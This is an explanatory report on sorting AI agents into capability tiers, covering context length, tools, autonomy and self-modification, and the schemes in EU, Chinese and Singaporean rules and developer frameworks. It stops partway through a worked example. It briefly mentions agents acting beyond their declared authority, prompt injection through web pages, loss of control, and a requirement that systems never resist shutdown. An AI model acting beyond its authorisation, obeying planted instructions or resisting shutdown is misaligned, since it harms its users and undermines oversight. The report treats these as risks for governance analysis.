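# Capability tiers for AI agents: context length, tool count, autonomy and self-modification as measures of risk

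## What AI agents are made of and why they are sorted into tiers

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, a system that reads receipts and files an expense claim is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to file one is not. Organisations already use agents for programming, research and customer service. Because agents act instead of only advising, regulators and developers have looked for ways to apply stricter rules to some agents than to others. One way is to sort agents into capability tiers, based on what they can do or on a proxy for it, and attach heavier duties to the higher tiers. The proxy could be how much text an agent can take in at once, how many tools it has, how closely people supervise it, how long it works alone, or whether it can alter its own code and the model inside it.

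Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the field has no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI's definition stresses getting tasks done independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree rather than drawing a dividing line. On their account, a system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more directly it acts. A chatbot that advises a human hacker is low on that scale, and a system that carries out the intrusion is high. Sorting agents into tiers means setting cutoffs on a scale like this one, which has several dimensions.

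### One agent, one task

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent filing the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, assigns a category and submits the expense through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it stops and asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. The user agrees, and the agent reads the policy and carries on.

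An agent runs as a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The model takes in and produces tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, executes the tool calls and manages the memory. It starts by assembling a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. In the expenses example, the flag on the hotel charge would reach the model this way, as added text.

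A tool is a function the agent can call to get information or to act outside the model. Anthropic points out that without tools, its model Claude could read a receipt but not file it.

Every tool result makes the prompt longer, so the prompt eventually reaches the limit of the context window, the most tokens, input and output combined, that a model can take into account at once. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which may be enough to fill the window. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter substitute, which can lose information. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its programming agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear.

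Memory is the information an agent keeps from one session to the next. A new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversation, but the agent can save notes, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, when the next session begins. An expenses agent with this feature could save the hotel cap so that it doesn't have to ask again next month. That would be a modest case of self-modification, which is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own memory, instructions, tools, code or parameters. The receipts task doesn't change the parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that are set in training and determine how a model behaves.

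The last component is permissions, which define what someone has authorised the agent to do. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the agent can read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. Claude Code also accepts finer rules for particular commands. According to Anthropic's glossary for the product, the harness checks rules that deny an action first and rules that allow it last, so a denial overrides any conflicting rule.

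Writers define the harness differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, uses the word for the software that runs the loop and calls the part that supplies tools and memory a scaffold. Anthropic's glossary more simply uses "harness" for all of it. Under either definition, this software accounts for much of what an agent can do. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) argues that capability belongs to the model and harness together, and cites an early demonstration with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model alone scored 48.1% on the programming test HumanEval. Inside a loop that let it work iteratively, it scored 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. Programming tests probably overstate the benefit of a harness, because a program can check the answers and the loop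 can try again. Still, a measure based only on the model would have rated GPT-3.5 the same with or without the loop.

### Capability, permission and risk

Capability is what an agent is able to do, permission is what it is allowed to do, and risk is how likely and how severe harm would be where the agent is used. Tiers could be based on any of the three, and an agent can easily rank high on one and low on another.

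What an agent can do depends on its tools as well as its model's skill. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "capability" for the underlying skill and "affordances" for the resources in an AI system's surroundings that let it affect the world. For example, a model may write excellent emails, but an agent can't send one without an affordance such as access to an email account. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which presents a framework for governing agents, defines capability as the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has. This second definition suits tiers better because it counts tools towards capability, and harm comes from what the whole system can do.

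*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats permission more formally. *K* is the set of actions an agent can produce, given its model, tools, credentials and surroundings. *A* is the ceiling of authority declared by the person or organisation behind the agent. Expanding *K* does not change *A*, and neither does a job description. A model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to draw up an order and request its execution. Such actions are in *K* but outside *A*, and a permission system exists to stop them.

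Whether a limit stops an agent depends on whether software enforces it or the prompt merely states it. Codex, for instance, runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. The sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from other sources, and Bolin says those tools have to enforce their own limits.

Supervision is likewise separate from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision and gives the example of an agent that runs continuously in the background, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. Another agent might have many tools but ask its user for feedback before acting. The calculator agent would rank below it on tool count but above it on autonomy.

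Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Both depend on the setting. Anthropic observes that an agent on a corporate laptop inside a company network has different data access and different stakes than the same agent on a personal phone. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's proposal for governing robots, bases its permission system on this point. Each authorisation covers one robot, one class of task and one site. A robot authorised to work autonomously in a warehouse needs a new authorisation for a care home, even though its abilities are the same in both places.

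Suppose an agent misreads one number in a thousand. If it reads hotel receipts, the accounts department will occasionally have to correct an error, but if it reads hospital dosage charts, an error could kill someone. Reid and colleagues conclude that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments, and that an organisation may reasonably tolerate more failures where little is at stake.

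### Why regulators want a proxy

Agents are sorted into tiers so that oversight can be proportionate to their risk. *Risk levels*, a guide to the AI Act from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, summarizes the principle as stricter regulation for higher risk. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* applies it to agents, arguing that closer scrutiny of the riskier systems allows lighter oversight of the low-risk ones.

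Taken literally, this calls for tiers based on risk itself, and some industries work that way. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For advanced AI, they judged risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They considered tests of a model's capabilities easier to run than risk estimates but less informative about risk. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, was easier still to measure but even less informative. The paper is two years old, but this ordering seems to depend more on what the quantities are than on the state of the technology in 2024.

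A regulator may settle for a proxy, an easily measured feature used in place of the capability or risk that matters. The threshold is the value of the proxy at which an agent moves into a higher tier.

A proxy is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute because it is easy to calculate and a developer can estimate it even before training starts. Outsiders, such as the companies that supply the computing power, can also verify it without seeing proprietary details. They think capability tests are unsuitable as a first filter because regulators need something they can measure easily and early. They would use compute only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Tool counts and unattended hours are properties of agents rather than models, so using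 them as proxies needs a separate justification.

There is also a legal reason. Schuett (2019) writes in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that a legal definition should be precise, so that anyone can tell whether a case falls under it, and practicable, so that they can tell with little effort and only the information people typically have. The demand for precision comes from the principle of legal certainty, under which EU rules must let people know exactly what their obligations are. The phrase "dangerously capable" fails that standard, whereas "more than ten tools" meets it, at least on its face.

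### Misses and false alarms

A proxy can put a dangerous agent in a low tier (a miss) or a harmless agent in a high one (a false alarm). Lawyers call definitions that make these errors under-inclusive and over-inclusive, respectively. According to Schuett, an under-inclusive rule is ineffective, while an over-inclusive one violates proportionality, the principle that regulation should go no further than its purpose requires.

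An invented example shows how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Of ten agents, three are dangerous, with 4, 12 and 30 tools, and seven are harmless, with 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 20 and 40. A rule that puts every agent with more than 10 tools in the high tier misses one dangerous agent (the one with 4) and produces three false alarms. A threshold of "more than 3" misses none but produces five false alarms, while "more than 25" produces only one false alarm but misses two dangerous agents. No threshold sorts all ten correctly. Heim and Koessler describe the same problem for training compute, where a low threshold may cover too much and a high one too little.

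The choice of threshold therefore depends on how much worse one error is than the other. A false alarm leads to paperwork, delay and perhaps a product that never ships, while a miss allows whatever harm the agent goes on to do, which may be none or very large. Reducing both errors at once requires a proxy that correlates more closely with the danger.

### A four-tier scheme for illustration

The scheme below is a construction for illustration, not any government's or company's policy, though some real rules use features of the same kind.

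| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | up to 32,000 tokens | up to 200,000 tokens | up to 1 million tokens | more than 1 million tokens |
| Tools | up to 3 | up to 10 | up to 50 | more than 50 |
| Longest unattended run | none: a human approves every action | 1 hour | 24 hours | more than 24 hours |
| Self-modification | none | may edit its own notes and prompts | may also edit its own code | able to change its parameters |

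An agent belongs in the lowest tier whose limits it meets on every row. One with three tools, no self-modification and a human approving each action would still be in tier 2 if its context window held 100,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. At that rate, tier 1 ends at about 80 pages and tier 3 at 2,500. Claude Fable 5.2, a current Anthropic model, has a window of 1 million tokens, at the tier 3 limit. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model from earlier in 2026, lists 1,050,000 tokens, slightly over that limit.

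An unattended run is the work an agent does between two human interventions. Tier 1 allows none, because a person approves each step. On the bottom row, tier 2 permits changes such as the notes that Claude Code saves for itself. In tier 3, an agent's "own code" means its harness, including the loop and the software that executes its tool calls. Changing the parameters means changing the model itself, and an agent that can do this goes into tier 4 even if it has a small context window, a single tool and a human approving everything it does.

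## Which features existing laws and frameworks use

The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on some AI than on others, but it has no tiers specifically for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, which falls under the Act's rules for models, and the finished agent usually falls under the rules for AI systems. In effect, the Act classifies the model mainly by how much computation went into training it, and the whole agent mostly by what it is for. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

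China and Singapore published schemes specifically for agents in 2026, and both give more weight to autonomy and to what an agent can access. China's is a policy document and Singapore's is a voluntary guide, so neither is a statute.

### Training compute

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute, together with an ability to generate language, images or audio. Providers of these models have basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation up to date, with exceptions for open-source models.

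Article 51 sets apart general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities or reach could lead to large-scale harm. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a model enters this class if its training exceeds 10^25 operations, which is 100 times the general-purpose threshold, or if the Commission designates it. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and the provider must notify the Commission. Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it finds capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the high-impact class.

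Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance company's copy of the text, contains seven criteria:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) training compute
- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, for example text or biological sequences
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its adaptability to new tasks, "its level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to"
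- (f) its impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

For example, a company might train a model with 4 × 10^24 operations and sell it as a programming agent that works overnight on customers' servers. The model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, because its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission could still designate it, citing its autonomy and tools under (e) and, if 12,000 businesses had registered for it, its presumed market impact under (f). Meeting (f) would not by itself establish systemic risk, because the presumption there covers only market impact.

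Autonomy and tool access are already grounds for a stricter tier in binding law, and according to the Commission's guidance on agents, they "can be decisive". The annex has no scale for either of them and no weights for trading one criterion against another. It also treats tools as something a *model* has access to, but the same model may have two tools in one company's product and fifty in another's, and the annex does not specify which product should count. A provider could calculate its position under the compute presumption, but it would have to guess how the Commission might interpret (e).

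Providers of models designated as having systemic risk must manage that risk. Under the Commission's guidance, they have to consider, among other things, a model's autonomous capabilities and agentic use. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the harms covered, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules, including by fines, since 2 August 2026.

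The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, contains no amendments to Articles 51 to 55, so the presumption in Article 51 is unchanged. Changing the 10^25 figure would not require another such law, because the European Commission says in its FAQ that it can adapt the systemic-risk threshold itself. This is useful because compute thresholds become outdated quickly.

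### The sector and the use

The AI Act classifies finished systems mainly by their use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. An agent whose scores are the main basis for shortlisting job applicants is high-risk however many tools it has. Its provider must run a risk management system, keep logs, provide for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. When the Commission prepared the original proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall outside every regulated category.

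A general-purpose agent fits awkwardly into this scheme because it has no single use. According to Mayer Brown, draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026 treats such a system as high-risk if the provider's instructions and marketing present it as broadly applicable and do not exclude high-risk uses. Two agents with identical models, tools and permissions could therefore end up in different tiers if only one provider's documentation rules out recruitment. This is a sensible way to allocate responsibility, but it classifies agents by their providers' declared intentions, and users may well do something else with them.

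Human involvement has a limited effect on the classification. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a person's decision, but this exemption is narrow under the draft guidance. Directing a human operator to the relevant data could qualify, but making a specific recommendation or evaluation would not, because it counts as playing a "decisive role" even when a person makes the final choice. A recruitment agent could not avoid the high-risk tier just because a manager clicks "approve" on its rankings.

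The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. A disclosure duty does already apply to agents that deal with people. Systems placed on the market after 2 August 2026 must make clear that they are AI, and under the Commission's guidelines an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Any agent that is reasonably likely to interact with people has to do this by default, however capable it is.

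China's scheme for agents also starts from the sector. On 8 May 2026 three government bodies issued a document usually translated as the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the Chinese government's website, names them as the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The document defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, regardless of how well they do any of these.

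Point 11 of the Opinions calls for tiered governance according to "application scenarios and potential impacts", in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide which uses are allowed and impose measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance, report information and follow platform and industry rules.

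Point 11 doesn't list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for agents in financial risk control, medical diagnosis, government approvals, the courts and public security, which seems a reasonable reading but is not in the provision. The Opinions identify 19 typical application scenarios, but these are areas where the government wants to promote agents, so they don't work as a list of high-risk uses. The filing, testing and recall measures are to be carried out under laws, regulations and standards, so a company could not work out its exact obligations from the document alone.

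The Opinions are easily confused with separate Chinese rules on AI services that imitate human interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Those rules apply because of how an agent presents itself and are not part of the tiering in point 11. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the rules took effect.

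### Autonomy and what an agent can reach

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) attributes privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control to features of agents such as high autonomy and elevated permissions. The Opinions classify decisions rather than ranking agents by either feature. Point 6 separates decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make itself. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

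As with the permission settings in Anthropic's apps, one agent can be allowed to search for flights, required to ask before paying for one, and barred from touching the user's savings. A single autonomy grade for the whole agent would not show those differences. But point 6 does not assign specific actions to the three groups, and Geopolitechs lists payments, deleted files, emails to customers and loan approvals among the cases product designers will have to settle.

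A Chinese draft standard, which the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released for comment on 15 July 2026, goes further towards grading capability. It covers AI applications in general, including agents. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), the draft classifies an application by its sector, its task (generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and its degree of capability and autonomy. It then assigns one of five security levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Where the assessments differ, the strictest applies, much as the illustrative four-tier scheme places an agent in the tier of its worst row.

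This draft comes closer to a capability tier than the other government schemes here, but it is far from adoption. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* gives 13 September 2027 as the closing date for comments.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), more carefully separates an agent's autonomy from the range of actions open to it. The framework calls this range the agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal. It depends on the agent's instructions, which may prescribe every step or leave the plan open, and on how often a human has to give approval.

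IMDA illustrates the difference between autonomy and action-space with three versions of a software engineering agent. The first can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking, but it can't write to files or reach external systems, so it has high autonomy and a small action-space. The second can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure, so it has low autonomy and a large action-space. The third has high autonomy and a large action-space because it can browse, write code, run tests and deploy the results independently.

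The framework then divides the sources of risk into those that make harm more severe and those that make it more likely. Severity depends on how much error the setting tolerates, whether the agent has access to sensitive data or external systems, whether it can change data or only read it, how wide its range of actions is, and whether those actions are reversible. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to external systems, and reliance on outside suppliers. External access can make harm more severe because an agent connected to outside services can leak data to them or disrupt them, and more likely because the agent can read web pages in which an attacker has planted instructions.

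An unsupervised agent whose only tool is a calculator may make more mistakes than a supervised one, but those mistakes can affect almost nothing. Because the framework counts autonomy as a factor in likelihood, it gives organisations a reason to treat such an agent as low-risk, which a tier based on autonomy alone would not.

IMDA's list of factors doesn't come with a formula for combining them, and the authority leaves organisations to form their own tiers. One that did so is Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on three questions: how severe an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

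- Password resets, access requests and similar tasks, about 60% of requests, go to the agent, which proposes a fix that the user confirms. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For about 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it before anything runs.
- The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software into live use.

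Dayos assigns tiers to tasks, so a single agent works under different rules from one request to the next. The case study reports no error rates, so it is evidence that a company can run tiers like these, but not that Dayos set the boundaries between them correctly. Other companies are not required to adopt these tiers. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide.

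### Capability itself

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed tiers based directly on what a system can do. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) bases a system's tier on how many of three properties it has to a high degree. Strong *autonomy* means performing many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Strong *generality* means a wide scope, including tasks the developer did not specifically train the system for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong *intelligence* means matching human experts on the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

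A system with none of the three properties is in tier 0, and its developer has no special duties. A system with one is in tier 1 and needs safety audits before deployment. The Institute puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in this tier because it excels at a single task. OpenAI's GPT-3 is also in tier 1 because it is general but not very competent. A system with two properties is in tier 2. Its developer must register with a national authority before training and show before deployment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. In early 2025 the example was OpenAI's o3, which was general and expert but not autonomous.

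A system with all three properties is in tier 3. Its developer would need advance approval of a safety plan and a mathematical proof (formal verification) that the system meets its specifications. The proof would have to cover controllability, including that the system never resists being turned off. Tier 4 is based on compute rather than the three properties. It would prohibit systems that use more than 10^27 operations in training, or more than 10^20 operations per second when running, until countries agreed to lift the cap.

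Many current agents probably belong in tier 3 by the Institute's own definitions. The Institute already considered o3 general and intelligent, and a model at least that good would gain the missing autonomy if it were put in a harness and allowed to work through long tasks without approval. Tier 3 requires proofs that the Institute said only "may soon" be possible. If they are not yet practical for large models, tier 3 in effect bans general agents with much autonomy. The Institute might accept that, given how dangerous it thinks such systems are, but it makes the line between "strong" and "weak" autonomy extremely important, and the definition specifies that line only with the word "significant".

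Leading developers' own safety frameworks also use capability, but they focus on specific dangerous abilities. They usually describe an ability that would enable severe harm, set out tests for whether a model has it or is approaching it, and list the safeguards the company promises to have in place if the model has it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then required safeguards before release. The "Critical" threshold was for models that could open unprecedented routes to such harm, and it required safeguards during development too.

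In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used "Critical Capability Levels" for a similar set of fields and added harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of that year matched capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", each a package of security and deployment measures. All three frameworks had thresholds for AI that automates AI research. They gave less weight to general autonomy. OpenAI, for example, listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research and did not give it thresholds like those for cybersecurity. The companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 wording may no longer be current.

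### Legal force and numerical cut-offs

| Scheme | Legal force | Features used | Numerical cut-offs | Consequences of a higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Training compute, or designation on criteria that include autonomy and tools | 10^25 training operations; 10,000 business users for presumed market impact | Assessment and management of large-scale risks |
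| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law, but these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Intended use; role as a safety component | None for agent features | Risk management, logs, human oversight, registration |
| China's Opinions on agents | Government policy document | Sector and potential impact; type of decision | None in points 6 and 11 | Filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors |
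| China's draft grading standard | Draft, open for comment until September 2027 | Sector, task, capability and autonomy | None in China Briefing's summary | One of five security levels |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guide | Action-space, autonomy, data access, reversibility and others | None among its risk factors | Tighter limits and more human approval, as the organisation decides |
| Developers' frameworks (2025 versions) | Company policy | Tested ability in specific dangerous fields | Thresholds mostly in words | Stronger safeguards before release or during development |
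| Future of Life Institute tiers | Proposal by a non-profit | Autonomy, generality, intelligence; compute | 10^27 training operations; 10^20 operations per second in use | From audits up to formal proof and prohibition |

All but one of the numbers in the table measure computation, and the other is a number of customers. Annex XIII sets no numerical cut-off on context length or the number of tools, and neither do point 11 of the Chinese Opinions, IMDA's risk factors or the Future of Life Institute's triggers. Some other jurisdiction may have adopted one.

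Tools matter in both Annex XIII and the Singapore framework, and IMDA considers what they can reach and change. Neither document lists the context window among its criteria. The closest item is IMDA's warning that persistent memory increases the risk when an agent can store sensitive data from one session to the next.

In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run through chat apps, IMDA tells organisations to avoid leaving the agent unsupervised "for extended periods", but does not specify a number of hours.

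## Context length as a measure of capability

Developers publish the size of a model's context window, so it is one of the easiest features to check. The EU, Chinese and Singaporean schemes nevertheless do not appear to set any tier by it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Long tasks need a lot of information. An agent repairing a large program has to know what is in many files and which repairs it has already tried.
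2. The context window limits how much information the model can use.
3. Longer tasks are riskier, because an agent that can complete them can do more damage.

If all three hold, a longer window lets an agent take on longer and riskier tasks, and a regulator could reasonably put that agent in a higher tier.

The premise that long tasks need a lot of information is mostly right. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, gives agents at least 12 hours for tasks such as large software changes and scientific analysis. On 17 of the tasks, the team compared one 12-hour run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six two-hour runs, with everything wiped after each. The continuous run scored 43.0 out of 100 and the restarts 36.1, so what the agent learned along the way added about seven points. It did not have to hold all of that in its context window, though, because it also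 kept its files.

The premise that longer tasks are riskier is weaker. An agent can delete a database or send a payment with one short tool call. An agent that summarises novels may read a million tokens a day and harm nobody. Hacking ability can also rise sharply while the context window hardly changes, so a regulator who tracked only context length could miss the increase. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on inputs of up to a million tokens, so both have very large windows. Without their usual safeguards, Sol turned 5.5% of a set of recently discovered software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra turned 39% into working attacks.

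The length of the context window doesn't determine how much information an agent can use. Models often can't make good use of everything in the window, and agents can use a great deal that is outside it.

### Advertised and usable context

The advertised window is the context length the developer publishes. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The usable context is the length over which a model does a task reliably, so it varies by task.

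Finding a passage is the easiest kind of long-context task. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes one test of this, MRCR v2, in which the model reads a long conversation where the user makes the same request several times, then has to reproduce one particular reply. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists scores that Anthropic published for the version with eight identical requests. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 36.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 18.5%. A rule based on window size would put Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 in the same tier, although Opus 4.6 was about four times as accurate.

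A model's context window can be larger than the model can reliably search. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on simple search tests, but its window ended at 256,000 tokens. When GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million, accuracy visibly declined beyond the old limit. Later models have largely fixed this, and the best can now find passages across nearly the whole window. On MRCR inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

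Reasoning over a long text is harder. In the GraphWalks test, a model receives a long list of links between points and must follow them outward from a starting point and report where they lead. The F1 score penalises both missing and wrong points. According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

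Models can also fail on inputs much shorter than their context windows. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models on yes-or-no questions that require increasingly long chains of deduction. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a depth of 16 and then declined. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the 50% expected from guessing by a depth of 22, and several other models fell to that level soon after a depth of 10. All the inputs were well within the advertised windows. Deeper problems also had longer inputs, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) comes closer to separating them because its synthetic tasks are all 128,000 tokens long. Leading models did well on many of the easier versions, but their scores fell sharply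 as the tasks got harder.

Agents show a similar decline. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models scored above 70% when the description of the agent's environment was 8,000 tokens long. Accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew, and the gaps between models widened from about 32,000 tokens. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a text and apply it. Most models solved 25–35% of the tasks when the text was under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% when it was over 32,000, though a longer text also contains more to learn. Both benchmarks date from February 2026, and current models probably do better on them.

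### How agents work past the limit

A model cannot access anything outside its context window, but the harness assembles each prompt and can swap material in and out. There are four common ways to do this, and agents often combine them.

In compaction, the harness replaces the full history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. In a very long session, the agent summarises its own summaries, and OpenAI warns that each round can drop details such as why an attempted fix failed.

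An agent with stored notes writes its findings to a file as it works and reads the file back later, so the notes don't go through repeated summaries. How much this helps depends on the model. In Anthropic's tests with the card game Slay the Spire, lasting notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

In retrieval, the full text stays in storage. The agent searches it for a word or a description, and the harness adds only the matching passages to the prompt. Codex can let GPT-6 Astra search its earlier context windows this way, so the model can recover a test result that it never wrote down if it has some idea of what to look for.

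The main agent divides the material among sub-agents, each a separate run of a model with its own empty context window. Each sub-agent reads its part and sends back a short report, and only the reports take up space in the main agent's window. Ten sub-agents with windows of 200,000 tokens can cover nearly 2 million tokens between them, although none reads all the material.

Even developers with access to a huge window can save money by using these methods. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory's entry for OpenAI's current model, says that the price per input token doubles for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, about a quarter of the window.

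Agents can work on codebases much larger than their context windows. Anthropic says the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day. Even at one token per line, that code would fill the model's million-token window 50 times. The agent wouldn't have needed to read every line, since it could search for the ones to change.

The harness can also greatly affect performance, even when the model and context window stay the same. Willison compares two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts agents in unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. Because the second harness made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from compaction.

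How well a model can answer questions from a shortened text depends on what remains in it. Arjmandi tested this with BABILong, which scatters simple facts (who went to which room, who picked up the milk) through passages from books. He cut each text to a quarter of its length in two ways. When he removed the middle regardless of its content, GPT-5.5 fell from 92% correct to 31%, and Opus 4.7 from 72% to 28%. When he kept every fact and removed only filler, GPT-5.5 rose from 93% to 95%, Opus 4.7 stayed at about 73%, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 33% to 43%.

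So a quarter of the space was enough, as long as it held the sentences that mattered. Arjmandi could select those sentences because the structure of the test identifies them, but an agent taking notes has to guess which parts of a text will matter.

### A 2-million-token codebase in a 32,000-token window

Suppose an agent has to look for security flaws in a codebase of 2 million tokens, or about 5,000 pages. Its window holds 32,000 tokens, which puts it in tier 1 on the context row of the illustrative four-tier scheme. An agent that took in the whole codebase at once would be in tier 4. The small agent can proceed as follows:

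1. The harness splits the code into portions of up to 24,000 tokens. Since 2,000,000 ÷ 24,000 is about 83.3, there are 84 portions. Each leaves 8,000 tokens of the window free for instructions, reasoning and notes.
2. The model reads one portion and writes 250 tokens of notes to a file. The harness then clears the window and loads the next portion.
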